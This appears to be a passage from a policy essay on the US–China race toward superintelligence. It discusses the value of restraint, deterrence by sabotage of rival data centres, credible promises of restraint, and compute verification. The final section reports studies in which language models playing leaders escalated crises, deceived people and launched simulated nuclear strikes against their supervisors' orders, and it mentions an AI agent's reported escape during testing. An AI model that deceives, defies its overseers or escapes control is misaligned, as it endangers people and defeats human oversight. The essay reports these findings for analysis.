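An example with invented numbers shows how these dangers compare with the benefit of winning. A government values winning the race at +100 and losing it at −100. A shared disaster would subtract another 1,000, whoever won. If both sides hold back, nothing changes, so the outcome is worth 0. But there is a 30% chance that the rival will cheat and win, so restraint is worth 0.3 × −100, or −30.

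| Government's chance of winning | Value of racing, leaving out disaster | Restraint is better if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −60 | 0% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 80% | +60 | 9% |

For a government with even odds of winning, racing is worth 0 before counting the risk of disaster. Each percentage point of risk lowers that value by 10, so at a 3% risk racing is worth −30, the same as restraint. A government that thinks it has an 80% chance of winning starts at +60, so it can accept a risk of up to 9% before racing becomes worse than restraint.

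Two governments that both put the risk of disaster at 5% may make different choices if one expects to win the race and the other thinks its chances are even. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, both will race, although at least one must be wrong. Showing a confident government that its lead is smaller than it thinks can encourage restraint as much as warning it about disaster does.

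If verification cut the chance that the rival cheats and wins from 30% to 10%, the thresholds would fall from 3% to 1% and from 9% to 7%. But the example overstates the case for restraint in one respect, because it leaves out the chance that a cheating rival causes the disaster by itself. If cheating carried the same risk of disaster as an open race, the thresholds would rise from 3% to about 4% and from 9% to about 13%.

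### A lead that might last

Daley raises the most serious objection to this reasoning. If a large enough lead would give the leading state a lasting monopoly, that state has no reason to join an agreement that weakens its position. If a lasting monopoly made winning worth 500 instead of 100 in the example, a government with an 80% chance of winning would race unless it put the risk of disaster above 41%.

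A government with only a 20% chance of winning in the original example prefers restraint even if there is no risk of disaster. The leader will notice this, and may take the weaker side's warnings as an attempt to slow it down. The weaker side also has reason to distrust the leader's proposals. Hatz cites a warning, drawn from the failure of the Baruch Plan, that an arrangement which locks in one country's advantage will not look fair to that country's rivals.

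In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Their opponents reply that a few months could be enough if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly.

James Fearon, a political scientist writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that even a very large lead in AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear power. The country would have to find and destroy nearly every enemy nuclear weapon in an operation it could never rehearse, while its opponent could use decoys and move its launchers unpredictably. Even if missile defences became perfect, the opponent could smuggle bombs into cities. On this view, winning the race is worth much less than the competitors expect, and the loser has less reason to attack. Fearon worries more about individuals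 and small groups using AI to make biological weapons, and thinks the United States and China may have a common interest in preventing this.

Countries may also have more to gain later in the competition. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares it to a marathon in which a country's score is what it gains from AI minus what it loses to accidents, misuse and disruption. According to the summary by RAND, the paper's publisher, even a modest advantage in coping with these problems could let a country that fell behind early pull ahead later.

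None of these answers will persuade a leader who is convinced that the monopoly would be real and permanent. But if Beijing shares that conviction, it has the strongest possible reason to attack before the Americans finish. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to this belief that whoever comes first will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. Mueller had earlier advised the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces, though he conceded that companies looking for investors have every reason to do so.

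The argument about loss of control holds up best against the objection, because a state gains nothing from a monopoly over a system that nobody controls. The case for restraint to a confident leader therefore depends heavily on how likely that leader thinks loss of control is.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that cannot persuade a rival to stop might try to deter it with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. Under this arrangement, no major power tries to dominate the world through superintelligence because each expects the others to sabotage the attempt.

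*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects is believable. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could delay the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that saw its rival approaching the danger point could begin with small acts of sabotage, move on to more serious ones and, if necessary, attack the data centres. The early steps would warn the rival that worse was coming.

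*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes tying the threat of sabotage to "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research carried out entirely by AI systems, because it could produce either a sudden lead or a loss of control. The paper also recommends that governments discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed, and eventually add agreed inspections.

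One objection is that the threat of sabotage is too weak to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a country loses about as much by stopping its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying is expensive because the project needs protection. Suppose that stopping and being sabotaged are both worth 0, and that an attempt has a 10% chance of escaping sabotage and achieving a win worth 100. The attempt is worth 10, so it is no longer worthwhile if protection costs 15. But the threat would fail against the country that most wants to dominate if that country valued winning at 500, because the attempt would then be worth 50.

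Poor information is a harder problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government could miss a real breakthrough or attack a project that was doing nothing unusual. If a rival had a 5% chance of making a dangerous leap in a given year, and spies reported 80% of real leaps but also raised a false alarm in 20% of ordinary years, only about one alarm in six would be real. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly sabotage ordinary work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race would create this problem, and that their proposals for openness would reduce it. They are right that a race would be opaque even without their scheme, but under the scheme governments would act on intelligence that may be wrong.

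Critics also say that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. Nobody has seen such a process from beginning to end, so a government would have to prepare for both timescales.

Sabotage could also become more violent over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening them with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. This could happen even if no government intended it, because companies have other good reasons to improve their security, such as preventing theft of their models.

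The threat of sabotage works best if each country leaves its AI projects exposed. Frelinger and Mueller instead recommend making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that nobody gains much by launching one. Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A government can start building resilience without its rival's agreement and without attacking anyone. But resilience does nothing to stop a rival's own system from escaping control, which sabotage might prevent.

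### Promising not to use the advantage

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether the United States could earn that trust. They consider an American promise not to threaten another country's survival, even with a decisive advantage, but do not ask the United States to stop building powerful AI. The promise is meant to serve American interests, because if China believed it, China would have less reason to start a war to prevent American dominance.

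The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. Penalties that would hurt the United States today might barely affect it once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Its intentions could also change, because new leaders take office and having so much power may change the current ones. Gorbachev had a similar worry at Reykjavik when Reagan offered to share missile defences that a later president would control.

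Patell and Guest show that the usual ways of proving good faith work badly here. Spending money in advance proves little, because a government that secretly planned to dominate would also pay to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable, and having spent the money would not weaken its reasons for breaking its promise. A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise is better, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking it. If an aggressive president valued domination at 500 and avoiding disgrace at 50, the president would accept the disgrace. American voters might not object, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to impose a penalty.

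For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave.
- Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert operations.
- Presidents could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force.

Each measure has weaknesses. Training does not reliably make models follow such documents, and anyone who holds a copy of a model can easily undo some of that training. New rules for weapons designed with AI might alarm Beijing by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

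Bolder proposals would put something valuable at risk. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An American government with overwhelming weapons might try to take them back, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Deciding how many chips to send would also be difficult, because a loss that is painful today might be trivial after rapid growth.

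Another idea is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. However, the owner might fool such a weapon into detecting an attack that never happened, and an enemy might fool it into missing a real one. A weapon that shuts down when it crosses a given border would be easier to trust, because it only has to detect its own location. The United States could also arrange for some of its own military data centres to lose power automatically if it struck first, although a false alarm would disarm it needlessly.

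All these schemes have to cover future AI systems and weapons. An AI system that refuses to help conquer anyone might still help design a successor that would agree to do so, or make a scientific discovery that leads to a weapon. China would also need to know that no secret system existed outside the scheme.

Patell and Guest conclude that the promise is hard to make credible if China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. They are more hopeful if China is unsure, which they consider more realistic. To use invented numbers, if China would lose 1,000 from being conquered and 100 from a preventive war, it should attack only if it thinks the chance of conquest is above 10%. If China is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, the United States must convince it that the chance of American leaders using it for conquest is below 10%.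 If China sees only a 30% chance that the United States will gain the advantage, that figure has to be below only about 33%, so modest reassurance might be enough.

This is the paper's most useful result because it gives ordinary diplomacy and legislation a goal. But China would have to accept the reassurance from a country that is still racing. A promise about conquest also would not address loss of control or careless deployment.

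### What inspectors could check

An agreement to limit the race itself would need verification. Daley considers a deal under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Both could keep developing AI, but neither could surprise the other. Some parts of the deal would be much easier for inspectors to check than others.

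| Subject | What they could check | What else they might learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production, sales and stocks | How quickly a country could expand its computing power | Chips that it uses abroad |
| Data centres | Location, size and electricity use | Bottlenecks, and which sites do secret work | Who is using the machines, and for what |
| Training | The amount of computing in a run | A company's methods and schedule | A run split between several sites |
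| Military use | Very little from outside | How weapons work and where they are weak | A civilian model moved to a military task |

Chips are a good starting point for inspections because few companies can make the most advanced ones, and each chip's speed is limited. Brundage suggests accounting for as much of a country's computing power as possible. If a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for 97% of them, 30,000 remain unaccounted for. A training run that needs 100,000 chips for 90 days would take 300 days on those 30,000. That might leave time to notice it, but if better methods halved the computing required, the run would take only 150 days.

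A limit on computing controls capability only indirectly. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities by doing more computing when it answers questions, without another training run. Monitors must also find a forbidden run before it ends, because the owner can copy the finished model.

The disclosure problem that Coe and Vaynman described for weapons inspections is severe for AI. One cluster of chips may serve shoppers, scientists and intelligence agencies, and even brief reports on its activity could reveal a laboratory's schedule when combined with satellite pictures and hiring records. Better AI makes the problem worse because it helps inspectors both find cheating and guess secrets from the same data. Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads governments to release less, the missing data feeds suspicion, and opponents of the agreement demand more intrusive checks.

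Special hardware might be able to confirm that a run had stayed below the limit without revealing anything else about it. Daley wants the inspected country to be able to check what the equipment collects and keeps, but he says nobody has shown that the approach would work against a determined state. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods for verifying the nuclear test ban, and there is unlikely to be that much time to do the same for AI.

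Military use of AI is the hardest to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with the 1987 missile treaty, whose inspectors could identify banned missiles by measuring neutrons. No instrument can measure whether an AI system is likely to do something disastrous.

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, which would make it easier to inspect. Their example is long-range missiles, which once stood on the same kind of launch pad as space rockets. By the 1970s the superpowers had moved their missiles into remote underground silos to protect them, which also made them easy to tell apart from space rockets. Governments and companies could likewise agree to run military AI on separate networks and hardware, or to give it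 markers that civilian systems lack. A state could still cheat by using an unmarked civilian model, so the idea would work best among countries and companies that all gain from keeping military and civilian AI separate.

### Evidence for a sceptical government

When Americans warn that AI may escape control, Chinese officials can reply that American companies are still building it. The warning would be more persuasive if it came with evidence Chinese scientists could reproduce. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which researchers had language models play national leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action.

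Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models in 2025 and found that models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and that better reasoning did not remove the problem. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. One of the models was Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so Beijing has some reason to see this as a problem for Chinese models as well as American ones.

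A sceptic could object that these were simulations and that better models have replaced all the ones tested. Each government could respond by running similar tests on its own latest systems. The case for restraint would be much stronger if the failures appeared in both countries' models and persisted after developers had tried hard to remove them, and weaker if they disappeared as models improved.

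Real incidents are harder to dismiss than simulations. The OpenAI agent's reported escape during testing might worry a security ministry if the company and its government were willing to share the records.

Even with good tests, a government would not know whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 10%. In the race example, a government with even odds of winning would hold back if new evidence raised its estimate of that chance from 1% to 5%, but one with an 80% chance of winning would keep racing.
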